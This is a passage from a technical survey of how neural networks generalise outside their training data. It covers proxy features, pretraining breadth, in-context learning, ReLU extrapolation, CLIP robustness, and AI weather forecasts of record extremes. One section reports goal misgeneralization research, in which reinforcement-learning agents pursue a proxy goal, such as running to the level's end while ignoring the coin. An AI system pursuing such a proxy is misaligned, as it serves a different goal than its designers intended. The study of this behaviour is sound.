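With σ² = 0.25 and 100 examples, the original data give a typical error of 0.15 when the features agree and 0.52 when they conflict. Doubling the spread of c makes c = 3 an ordinary value but lowers the error variance by only 6% when the features conflict. Widening the range therefore helps with conflicts only if it adds inputs where the features disagree.

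A few strong counterexamples can be enough. If e has a standard deviation of 3 in 2% of the examples and 0.3 in the rest, its overall variance rises to 0.27, and the error variance on the conflict falls from 109 units to 43. The formula depends on n Var(e), the total amount of disagreement, so discarding examples on which the features agree would not help here. Subsampling does work in large networks, because it changes how much they would have to memorise.

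The spread of e also affects how soon gradient descent learns to separate c from p, which it does only in the slower of the two training stages described earlier. At the same step size, doubling the spread of e makes that stage 3.7 times as fast, while doubling the spread of c speeds it up by less than 2%.

### Moving the coin

The best-known experiment on the share of counterexamples uses *reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and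 ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will often hit it by accident, so the success rate can be misleading. In the later paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved. That was 3.63 percentage points above the paper's baseline, and the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava might explain the difference.

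When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the range of positions instead. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. That range excluded most positions, but it was wide enough that running to the end no longer always led to the coin. In this game, then, separating the coin from the end of the level mattered more than covering every position.

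Small displacements in training are not always enough to change the feature an agent uses. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, first with the cheese always in the top right corner and then with it anywhere in a region around that corner. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew from size 1 to 16, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, possibly because an agent heading for the corner ends up near the cheese anyway, so each small displacement is only a weak counterexample to that strategy.

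Another maze experiment shows that training data can vary in one respect but not in another. The agent learned to reach a yellow line that appeared in random places, so location could not serve as a proxy. But the target was always both yellow and a line. When the researchers offered a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built three maze games to measure how rare the counterexamples can be. They varied the share of training levels on which the true goal and a proxy goal require different behaviour, from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

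There is a simple reason to expect some threshold. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and the goals conflict in a share α of the levels. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. If training stops within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, the agent may still follow the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen, but their theorem does not cover inductive bias, so it cannot be used to predict whether it will.

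They also tested a remedy that selects training levels by *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward in that level. An agent that follows the proxy has high regret in levels where the goals conflict, so training repeats those levels more often. In the game where the cheese was usually in a corner, every regret-based method worked with a 1% share of these conflict levels. The strongest method, which was given the best possible reward for every level, worked in all three games at every share above zero, even one in 100,000.

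Developers usually have to estimate the best possible reward, and with a rough estimate, one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. Selecting levels also can't help if none of them contain conflicts, unless the method can create conflicts by editing existing levels. And it relies on the reward being correct in the rare levels where conflicts arise.

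Modern systems usually go through several stages of training, which may favour different goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents with over 100 sequences of stages and tests each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It aims to predict an agent's behaviour from its whole training history, since the share of counterexamples in any single stage may not determine that behaviour.

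### Pretraining and grammatical features

Broad data from an earlier stage of training can change which feature a model relies on later. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also used the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then trained each model further on 20 yes-or-no tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted the label perfectly. In one task, the positive sentences had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". The test sentences had only one of the two features.

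When only one feature predicted the label, most models learned it well, even with little pretraining. But when a surface feature and a grammatical feature both predicted the label, models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public model followed the grammatical feature with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface one.

The researchers then replaced a small share of the training sentences with counterexamples that supported the grammatical feature.

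| Words in pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | No complete switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partly switched with none |

In one task, the public model needed only ten counterexamples among 10,000 sentences. But the benefit of pretraining varied between tasks. The models had little preference for sentence length over grammar but a strong preference for whether a sentence was in title case.

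These results can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its breadth, because the public RoBERTa was also pretrained on news and other web pages, while Warstadt and colleagues pretrained their own models only on Wikipedia and books. Capacity can't explain the trend from 10 million words upwards, because those models were the same size as the public one. Only the models pretrained on 1 million words were smaller.

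*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) controls the variety of the sentences more directly. It studies models that turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for a sentence such as "My unicorn that can sing does move". Models trained on sentences with little variety in structure memorised patterns from particular examples, while those trained on more varied sentences learned a general rule. These models were more likely to learn the main-clause rule when a larger share of the sentences had a clause in the middle, as in the second unicorn sentence.

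*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses the same task and states that the question examples in training always fit both rules. The evidence that determines which rule the network learns must therefore come from the other sentences. The least-squares calculation doesn't cover this effect because it treats the features as fixed and considers only one task. In a network, related data can apparently make the core feature easier to use without including any labelled counterexamples.

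The same paper trained 80 networks for each combination of model size and data, differing only in their random seed. Their scores on sentences where the rules give different answers formed two clusters. An average score in the middle can therefore come from a mixture of networks that follow different rules, and a single training run is weak evidence of the effect of the data.

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) varies the kind of evidence while keeping the amount of text fixed. It makes two training sets of equal length from Wikipedia in each of four languages (English, German, Russian and Japanese). One set leaves out all the sentences that support the rule based on sentence structure, and the other includes them, so any difference between the resulting models should come from those sentences.

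### How many tasks a transformer needs

Training data can also be narrow because it contains too few different tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. Each task had eight hidden weights, and the right answer was the weighted sum of eight input numbers plus noise. Each prompt gave up to 16 worked examples from one task. The researchers trained on a fixed set of M tasks and varied M.

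A model can solve these prompts by recalling its training tasks. It compares the worked examples with each training task and averages the tasks' weights, counting the best-fitting tasks most. At the noise level in the experiment, one task counts about 55 times as much as another if its total squared error is lower by 2. The model can also calculate the weights directly from the examples by *ridge regression*, a form of least squares that pulls the estimates slightly towards zero. Recall is the best possible method on the training tasks, but it does badly on tasks unlike any of them.

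The main model switched methods at a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, or about 16,000 to 33,000. Below it, more training examples from the same tasks moved the model's predictions towards recall of those tasks and made it worse on new ones. Above it, more examples moved the predictions towards ridge regression, even though recall would have given a lower training error.

Capacity can change the number of training tasks at which a transformer stops relying on recall. A smaller transformer switched between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised this threshold, though widening the main model had no effect. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. These results fit the earlier finding that spare capacity allows memorisation, but limited capacity is probably not the whole explanation. Raventós and colleagues found that the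 main model did better on new tasks than even a version of recall that blurs the stored tasks by the best possible amount.

Later work finds evidence of the switch in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds it consistently, including in a task about drawing balls from urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trains models on sequences from many random chains, each with its own probabilities for the next symbol. Above about 256 chains, the models could memorise only some of them. The paper estimates by extrapolation that they would memorise none above about 5,000.

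The number of tasks is only one measure of breadth, because thousands of tasks may all be similar. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents each task as a point on a sphere, trains models only on tasks within a certain angle of one pole, and tests them on tasks near the opposite pole. Models began to solve the distant tasks once the training region extended about 120° from its pole, whatever the number of dimensions. On an ordinary sphere, that region covers 75% of the surface. The coin experiment needed only a fifth of the positions, so the coverage a model needs depends heavily on the problem.

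### From storing examples to storing features

A toy model shows what such a switch can look like inside a network. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) used the kind of network from earlier work on superposition. Its inputs had 10,000 features, each present in one example in a thousand. The network had to compress each input into two numbers and then reconstruct it.

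With few training examples, the network stored the examples themselves, spacing them evenly around a circle, and the directions of the individual features formed no clear pattern. With many examples, it arranged five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest, so it could reconstruct part of any new input that contained one of those five. Between these extremes, adding examples first raised the error on new inputs and then lowered it, a pattern called *double descent*.

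Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced the pattern. In Jermyn's runs, the network began storing features at 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and the error in between was far higher. Neither he nor the original team could explain the differences. The evidence that the switch happens is therefore stronger than the evidence for how many examples it takes.

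Jermyn also varied how often each feature appeared. Networks learned features once the data contained each one about ten times, and changing the penalty on large weights did not change this threshold. The threshold was less exact for networks that compressed the input into more than two numbers. If it held for a feature that matters only on extreme inputs and appears once in 100,000 examples, a network would need about a million examples to learn it. Those examples would need to be varied, because repeated ones can displace a feature. In one run with 30,000 examples, the network learned an item repeated five times in place of one of the five features.

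*Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for this kind of switch. When the weights start very small, the hidden units change direction before they grow. With few examples, they can settle on a great many directions, which lets the network fit each example. With many examples, the noise averages out and the units gather around a few directions that reflect the true rule. The network then behaves like a much narrower one and does not memorise the noise.

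For data generated by a linear rule, they prove that training ends near the least-squares solution (the one in the calculation at the start of this section) once the number of examples exceeds roughly the cube of the number of inputs. The proof requires inputs that vary about equally in every direction, which rules out near-duplicates such as c and p. The result supports the idea that more data can prevent memorisation, but it does not show that a network would learn to separate a core feature from a close proxy.

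Memorising rare examples can also be useful. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026) study a linear model with many features, some of which appear only once in training. They show that the model can learn such a feature if it appears alongside common ones whose effects are clear. On a test input that combines t of these rare features, the squared error is roughly σ²t, where σ² is the noise variance. The least-squares formula gives the same result. A feature that takes the value 1 or −1 in one of n examples has a variance of 1/n, and dividing σ²/n by 1/n gives an error of σ² for each rare feature.

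The network also needs a design that lets it combine what it has learned about each feature separately. Zhou and colleagues trained image networks to add three handwritten digits, with 9 appearing least often. A network that processed each digit separately could add unfamiliar combinations containing a 9, while one that processed the three digits as a single picture did much worse.

### Diverse images and CLIP

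The largest experiments on the breadth of training data concern CLIP models. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multimodal Models Have Outlier Features and Encode More Concepts*, measured how well these models recognise ImageNet's categories in five altered test sets, including one of sketches. They report *effective robustness*, which is how far a model's accuracy on these sets exceeds what its ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. That prediction uses a line fitted to models trained on ImageNet.

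| Network | Pretraining data | Effective robustness | After further training on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M | 7% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | CC-12M | 14% | 7% |
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's collection | 21% | 8% |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-400M | 24% | 13% |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 26% | 12% |
| ViT-B-16 | OpenAI's collection | 31% | 14% |

The same networks trained only on ImageNet scored 2% or less. Crabbé and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes CLIP's robustness to the quality and diversity of its pretraining data, and their own figures fit it. CC-12M is smaller than YFCC-15M but produced twice the robustness in the same network. LAION-2B is five times as large as LAION-400M but added only two percentage points. The source of the pictures therefore mattered more than their number, although these comparisons do not separate diversity from quality.

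Further training on ImageNet removed much of the gain, so a narrow later stage can undo part of the benefit of broad pretraining.

The test sets may also overstate the robustness of models trained on web pictures. CLIP's web training data could easily contain sketches, which would put the sketch test within its training range but outside that of an ImageNet model. Effective robustness also measures accuracy, so it cannot show which features a model relies on.

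Crabbé and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the networks by counting how many of 1,197 labelled concepts, such as textures and objects, they could detect in each network's last layer. OpenAI's ResNet-50 had 507 before further training on ImageNet and 311 afterwards. But networks with more concepts were not always more robust. The ResNet-50 pretrained on YFCC-15M had 652 concepts but only a third of the robustness of OpenAI's.

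### Limits of broader data

Data from many sources can contain the same proxy throughout, as several question-answering datasets do. In the least-squares example, pooling ten equally large sources with the same relation between c and p divides every error variance by ten, so the error variance when the features conflict is still about twelve times as large as when they agree. If instead the proxy has a different fixed offset in each source, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3 across sources, pooling doubles the variance of e. The error variance when the features conflict then falls from 109 units to 59, before counting the effect of the extra examples.

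The counterexamples may also occur only at moderate values, as they would for a weather model trained without the strongest cyclones. This does not harm a linear model, because the effect of e is the same at every value of c. A more flexible network could rely on c where the training data contains conflicts and on p everywhere else.

Broader data can also add tasks that compete for the network's capacity. In the linear network of Huang and colleagues, a feature's utility is the error it removes multiplied by its task's share of the examples. If a network already uses p, switching to c removes a squared error equal to the variance of e, which is 0.09 in the original data. Suppose broader data doubles the spread of e, raising that variance to 0.36, but also adds so many other tasks that this one makes up only a tenth of the examples. The gain from using c then falls from 0.09 to 0.036. A network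 without room for every feature could therefore become less likely to learn the core feature, even though its training data contains more disagreement than before.

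## What a network computes beyond its training range

Some inputs will fall outside any training range, and the network still returns an answer for them. That answer depends on which feature the network relies on and how its output continues once that feature leaves the range. In networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, the output continues in a straight line.

### Why the line is straight

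With one input x and one hidden layer, the output of a ReLU network is

f(x) = b + a₁ max(0, w₁x + b₁) + a₂ max(0, w₂x + b₂) + …

Each unit switches on or off at a single value of x. Between two neighbouring switching points the same units are active, so the output is a sum of straight lines, which is also a straight line. A network with twelve hidden units therefore has at most twelve bends. To the right of the last bend, only the units with a positive input weight w are active, and the slope is the sum of their products aw, where a is a unit's output weight. Deeper networks can have far more straight pieces, but the number is still finite, so the output eventually becomes linear along any direction.

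This argument doesn't show how soon the output becomes straight, since a bend could in principle lie at x = 1,000. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the output straightens quickly for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error, in the infinitely wide limit that the neural tangent kernel describes. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance. The constant can differ between directions, so a network can learn |x|, which has slope 1 on one side and −1 on the other.

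To check this in ordinary networks, Xu and colleagues trained more than 2,000 combinations of network and dataset. They fitted straight lines to the predictions along random directions, starting at the edge of the training data and extending outward by ten times the size of the training range. In over 96% of cases, the line explained more than 99% of the variance. A straight line fitted to a perfect parabola over the same stretch would explain roughly 95%, so the result rules out strong curvature but not a slight bend.

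### A parabola continued at its edge slope

Suppose a ReLU network learns y = x² from data on [−2, 2]. At x = 2 the parabola has height 4 and slope 4, so a network that fits it closely continues beyond that point along the line 4x − 4. At x = 5 it predicts 16 instead of 25. The gap is (x − 2)², which reaches 64 at x = 10.

A wider network can use more pieces. The table assumes pieces of equal length that meet on the parabola.

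| Pieces on [−2, 2] | Largest error inside the range | Prediction at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 13 |
| 40 | 0.0025 | 15.7 |
| 400 | 0.000025 | 15.97 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of pieces cuts the error inside the range a hundredfold. Outside the range, more pieces only bring the prediction closer to a limit of 16. More data from the same range has a similar effect. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with twelve hidden units on x² over [−3, 3]. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the improvement came from placing the bends better.

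### Linear targets and missing directions

Continuing in a straight line is correct for a linear target only if the training data determine the slope in every direction. If a network learns y = x from positive values alone, the rules "x" and "max(0, x)" fit equally well, but at x = −3 the first gives −3 and the second gives 0. A linear model that fits the same data must give −3, because it has only one slope.

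Xu and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions as before, a network converges to a linear target as the number of training examples grows if the training distribution includes inputs in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors far from the training data were small when this condition held and much larger when some input coordinates were always positive or one coordinate never varied.

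They connect this to proxies. If camels appear only in deserts, the training data lack some combinations of animal and background, and the directions that lead to them. In the running example, if p always equalled c, every training point would lie on one line, and the data would not determine the prediction at c = 3, p = 0. A small error e formally meets the condition, since the data then include points such as c = 0.1, p = 0. But the theorem describes the limit of unlimited data, and the least-squares calculation in the previous section shows how slowly a model approaches that limit when c and p rarely disagree.

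### Other units and layer normalisation

Other kinds of unit extrapolate differently. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units on x² over [−3, 3] and tested them outside that range. With sigmoid units, whose output levels off in both directions, the predictions flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, both above the value of 9 that x² reaches at the edges of the training range.

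GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that many language models use, is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. The GELU network still grew in both directions. Of its 64 units, the 34 with positive input weights dominated on the right, where the slope settled at 5.50, and the 30 with negative weights gave a slope of −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, compared with a true value of 40,000. The same thing happened in 14 of 15 networks of various widths, and in the exception every input weight had ended up positive. The result is less surprising than Rocha and colleagues suggest, because ReLU units are one-sided too and ReLU networks also grow in both directions. It does confirm that linear continuation also occurs with units that have no sharp corner.

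*Layer normalisation* has a larger effect. It rescales a layer's activity to a fixed mean and spread, so making a large input a hundred times larger barely changes what the later layers receive. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the network's expected output within a fixed limit for every possible input. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The guarantee depends on how gradient descent chooses the weights, because a normalised network can have weights that fit the training data perfectly and still give unlimited outputs.

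In tests on simple curves, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised networks soon levelled off. Levelling off prevents absurdly large predictions, but it is wrong when the target keeps rising. If a normalised network is trained on y = x, its error grows with distance from the training range, whereas an ordinary network can be right. Levelling off may also be one reason that forecasts of record weather are too mild.

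### Drift towards the best constant guess

Inputs such as photographs can become unfamiliar without any quantity growing large. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions on such inputs often drift towards a constant close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. For a model trained with squared error, that guess is the average answer in the training data, and for a classifier it is the share of each class.

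They tested this on eight datasets:

- CIFAR-10, with artificially corrupted test images
- ImageNet, with sketches and artistic renditions as test images
- OfficeHome, with pictures of household and office objects in different styles
- two sets from BREEDS, one of living things and one of objects, with new subtypes of familiar classes
- skin-lesion images from patients in different countries
- UTKFace, a set of portraits labelled by age, with blurred test images
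- Amazon reviews by different groups of users

For each test set, Kang and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could tell it apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the predictions generally came to the constant. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others, because its test set included only reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident about those, which would bring the predictions closer to the constant anyway.

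Their explanation is that the weights of a trained layer respond mainly to the few directions of activity that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce activity partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. Each layer also adds biases, which are fixed numbers that don't depend on the input. When the signal fades, the biases determine the output, and in the networks they examined this output was close to the best constant prediction. For example, suppose the biases in an age model add up to an average age of 33 and the features of an old face add 40. If blurring shrinks those features to a tenth of their size, the prediction falls from 73 to 37.

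Kang and colleagues measured the shrinking signal in networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and proved a version of it for deep ReLU networks, but only for inputs of limited size. The proof cannot extend to inputs that grow without limit, because a ReLU network without biases gives ten times the output when its input is ten times as large. The drift towards a constant is therefore compatible with the linear continuation that Xu and colleagues found.

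The forum post *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes* makes a similar distinction between inputs from which a model can no longer extract relevant information and inputs whose features it can still read but at values never seen in training. The post contains no experiments, but the distinction fits the two sets of results. If a feature fades until the network can't detect it, the prediction should drift towards the constant. If the feature remains detectable and grows, the prediction should continue in a straight line, or level off if the network has saturating units or normalisation.

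A designer can use the drift toward a constant by choosing the constant. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, where a correct class earned 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant guess favours abstaining. As the images became less familiar, these networks abstained more often, while ordinary classifiers almost never did.

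### Building the right curve into the network

A network can continue a curve correctly beyond its training range if its architecture already builds in that type of curve. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studies *polynomial networks*, which multiply the outputs of several layers together element by element. Far from the training data, each factor is roughly linear, so a product of two can grow like x² and a product of three like x³. The paper proves that a very wide network with N factors extrapolates as a polynomial of degree at most N. It also extends the result on linear extrapolation to ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer.

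The training data still have to cover the right directions. Wu and colleagues trained a polynomial network on x₁² + x₂², and it extrapolated correctly when the training data lay all around the origin but failed when both inputs were always positive in training. They also state a theorem that a network with two factors learns any quadratic function exactly if the data include one point in each direction along every axis. This can't hold in general, because the function x₁x₂ is zero at all four such points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A function that is zero everywhere would fit those data equally well.

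On a less artificial task, arithmetic on pairs of handwritten digits, the multiplications raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 62% to 83% in a convolutional network and from 44% to 55% in a simpler one. Training had included each digit in other pairs, so the task tested new combinations rather than extreme values. The gains almost disappeared when answers within 1 of the correct value were also accepted.

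Too much curvature can also make extrapolation worse. When Xu and colleagues used units that square their input, a network with one hidden layer extrapolated a quadratic function well, but one with three hidden layers did not, because squaring three times can produce powers up to x⁸. Even a tiny error in the coefficient of x⁸ causes a very large error in the output far from the training data.

Another option is to supply the nonlinear term as an input. If a ReLU network receives x² as well as x, it only has to learn a linear function, and it can then predict 25 at x = 5. Xu and colleagues gave a network that predicted the motion of bodies under gravity a term that already included the division by distance cubed, and its predictions improved for masses and distances outside the training range. The term made the remaining relation close to linear, though it contained no new information.

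Rocha and colleagues turn this pattern into a general criterion, which they call *exactness at inference*. A system generalises to an input outside its training distribution only if the operation it carries out there has the same structure as the process that generated the data. The architecture must be able to represent that process, and the data must determine which of the representable rules is the right one. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but if the training data include only three teeth, it won't produce the other forty-seven.

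The criterion also applies to systems that reason with logical rules. Differentiable inductive logic programming, for example, uses gradient descent to search for a logic program and then runs only the program. One such program, learned from the integers 0 to 6, works on integers of any size. Logic Tensor Networks do not meet the criterion, because they still use fitted networks to evaluate whether a statement about a new object is true. For mixed systems, Rocha and colleagues propose that a result has the limits of every fitted part used to compute it. If a network receives only an object's distance, its output is exactly the same at every angle, but the way the output changes with distance is still an approximation.

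The criterion is a useful guide to exact rules, but many applications need only a good approximation slightly beyond the data. On [−6, 6], the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks, even though it fails the criterion just as clearly. Rocha and colleagues also say that high accuracy on new data would not refute the criterion, which makes it hard to test on large networks.

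### Which feature continues, and how

A network that can represent the right curve may still apply it to the wrong feature. Suppose the right answer is c², the training data cover values from −2 to 2, and p nearly equals c throughout. Then c² and p² fit the data almost equally well. The table compares a network that uses only c with one that uses only p, each on an input where the feature it uses is extreme.

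| How the network continues | Uses c, at c = 5, p = 2 (right answer 25) | Uses p, at c = 2, p = 5 (right answer 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off at the edge value | 4 | 4 |
| Straight line | 16 | 16 |
| Exact square | 25 | 25 |

The predictions are the same in both columns, but the best way to extrapolate depends on which feature the network uses. If it uses c, the exact square is right and levelling off is off by 21. If it uses p, these results are reversed. An architecture that extrapolates better therefore makes a proxy more harmful when the proxy is the feature that becomes extreme.

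When c is extreme and p stays at 2, the network that uses p outputs 4 whatever its architecture. Because p is still within its training range, changing how the network extrapolates can't help.

Kang and colleagues report an exception that may be a real case of a proxy becoming extreme. Blurring the portraits moved their age model's predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise raised the predicted ages and increased the activity inside the network. They suggest that the model had learned to use uneven skin texture as a proxy for wrinkles. Blurring would remove that texture, and noise would add more of it than any face in the training data had. They did not test this explanation, which would require changing the texture without changing the wrinkles.

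## Weather forecasting as a test on unseen extremes

Weather forecasting is a large real-world test of learned models on extreme inputs. Physics-based models provide a comparison because they solve equations of atmospheric motion that hold for record storms as well as ordinary ones. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather that combines past observations with a physics-based model. Their training data usually cover about forty years, starting in 1979. New extremes keep occurring, and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) notes that hot records over land are now broken several times as often as they would be in a stable climate.

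### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025) directly controlled the training range of FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses its output to predict the next six. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre. In the ERA5 data, a central pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Categories 3–5 on the standard hurricane scale, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5.

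The researchers made five training sets from the years 1979–2015 and trained five networks on each. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023.

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% of the data, none of it with Category 3–5 storms | About the same |
| All Category 3–5 storms, also 25% of the data | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
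| Category 3–5 storms in the Western Pacific | Well below 970 hPa for many Pacific storms |
| Category 3–5 storms in the North Atlantic | Well below 970 hPa for many Atlantic storms |

Sun and colleagues ran 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee (2023) with each kind of network, varying the starting weather slightly. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full data reached Category 5. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms kept the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. When these networks started from storms already stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that the storms would weaken.

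The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on ordinary weather, on Category 1–2 storms, and on the paths of Category 5 storms, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

These forecasts almost stopped intensifying near the training limit, whereas the output of many networks continues in a straight line beyond the training data. The way the researchers removed the storms may be partly responsible. FourCastNet's training compares its predictions with the next two time steps, so they also had to remove the 12 hours before each strong storm. This left out the hours in which storms strengthened towards 988 hPa but kept the hours after they had weakened past it. Too many of the remaining storms near the limit were therefore weakening, and a network that learned correctly from them would forecast too little strengthening. This explanation applies less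 directly to forecasts that began well below 988 hPa.

### What the transfer between oceans suggests

FourCastNet networks trained without strong Atlantic storms still forecast Category 5 strength for many Atlantic storms, so they must have relied at least partly on features that cyclones in different oceans share. They could instead have learned that Atlantic storms stay above 988 hPa, because the training set had no counterexamples to that rule and the networks' inputs implicitly contain location.

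The transfer was incomplete, as the networks trained without strong Pacific storms matched the fully trained ones on only 3 of 13 Pacific storms. Sun and colleagues suggest that these networks had seen too few strong storms. That explanation is plausible for the Western Pacific, which accounted for about half of the data removed in the global experiment, but less convincing for the North Atlantic, which accounted for only about 9%. The networks may therefore also have relied somewhat on location.

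The networks trained without strong tropical storms had still trained on many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but this training did not transfer to strong tropical storms. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from a different process, and their low pressure often comes with light winds, whereas in the tropics the wind usually strengthens as the pressure falls. The training data therefore included such low pressures, but not in combination with the structure of a tropical cyclone.

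Even the fully trained networks did not learn all the physics of these storms. In a real cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. Sun and colleagues found that the forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. So a network can predict a storm's central pressure fairly well without reproducing the relation between its pressure and wind.

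These experiments covered one model and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect the same failure in newer models because those learn in a similar way, but they did not test any.

### A global assessment of records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested more models and more kinds of weather but did not retrain anything. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A record was any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same place and calendar month. In 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. (One heatwave can produce thousands, because each grid cell and time counts separately.)

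Across all weather in 2020, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. On record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at almost every forecast length, and the gap was widest for short forecasts. The AI models also predicted too few records, and they forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm.

The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. HRES's error was nearly constant on cold records, and HRES only slightly underestimated large margins on heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they had an "implicit cap" near the most extreme value in training. They found the same pattern in data from 2018 and in versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather built for operational use.

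### How squared error mutes extremes

A model trained on squared error can underestimate extremes even when they are well within its training range. Suppose that, given today's weather, the temperature in three days is equally likely to be 36 °C or 40 °C. Forecasting 38 °C gives a squared error of 4 either way, whereas forecasting 40 °C gives 0 or 16, an average of 8. The model therefore learns to forecast 38 °C, the average outcome. If the local record is 39 °C, the model will not forecast a record, although there is a 50% chance of one.

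This averaging also produces errors that grow with the size of the extreme. Let y be the difference between the actual temperature and its usual value. Suppose y is the sum of a part that a perfect model could predict and an independent part that it could not, both normally distributed with mean 0, and that the predictable part accounts for a share s of the variance. Among all the days with a given y, the perfect model's average forecast is sy, by the same regression to the mean that separates two correlated features. Its average shortfall is

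(1 − s)y.

With s = 0.9, the average forecast is 9 degrees above normal on days that turn out 10 degrees above normal, and 13.5 on days that turn out 15 above. The shortfall rises from 1 degree to 1.5, even though this model has no cap and uses all the available information. With a hard cap at the old record, each degree above the record would add a full degree of error instead of a tenth. How fast the error grows is therefore better evidence for a cap than the fact that it grows, but even the rate is hard to interpret when the data combine places where the weather is more and less predictable.

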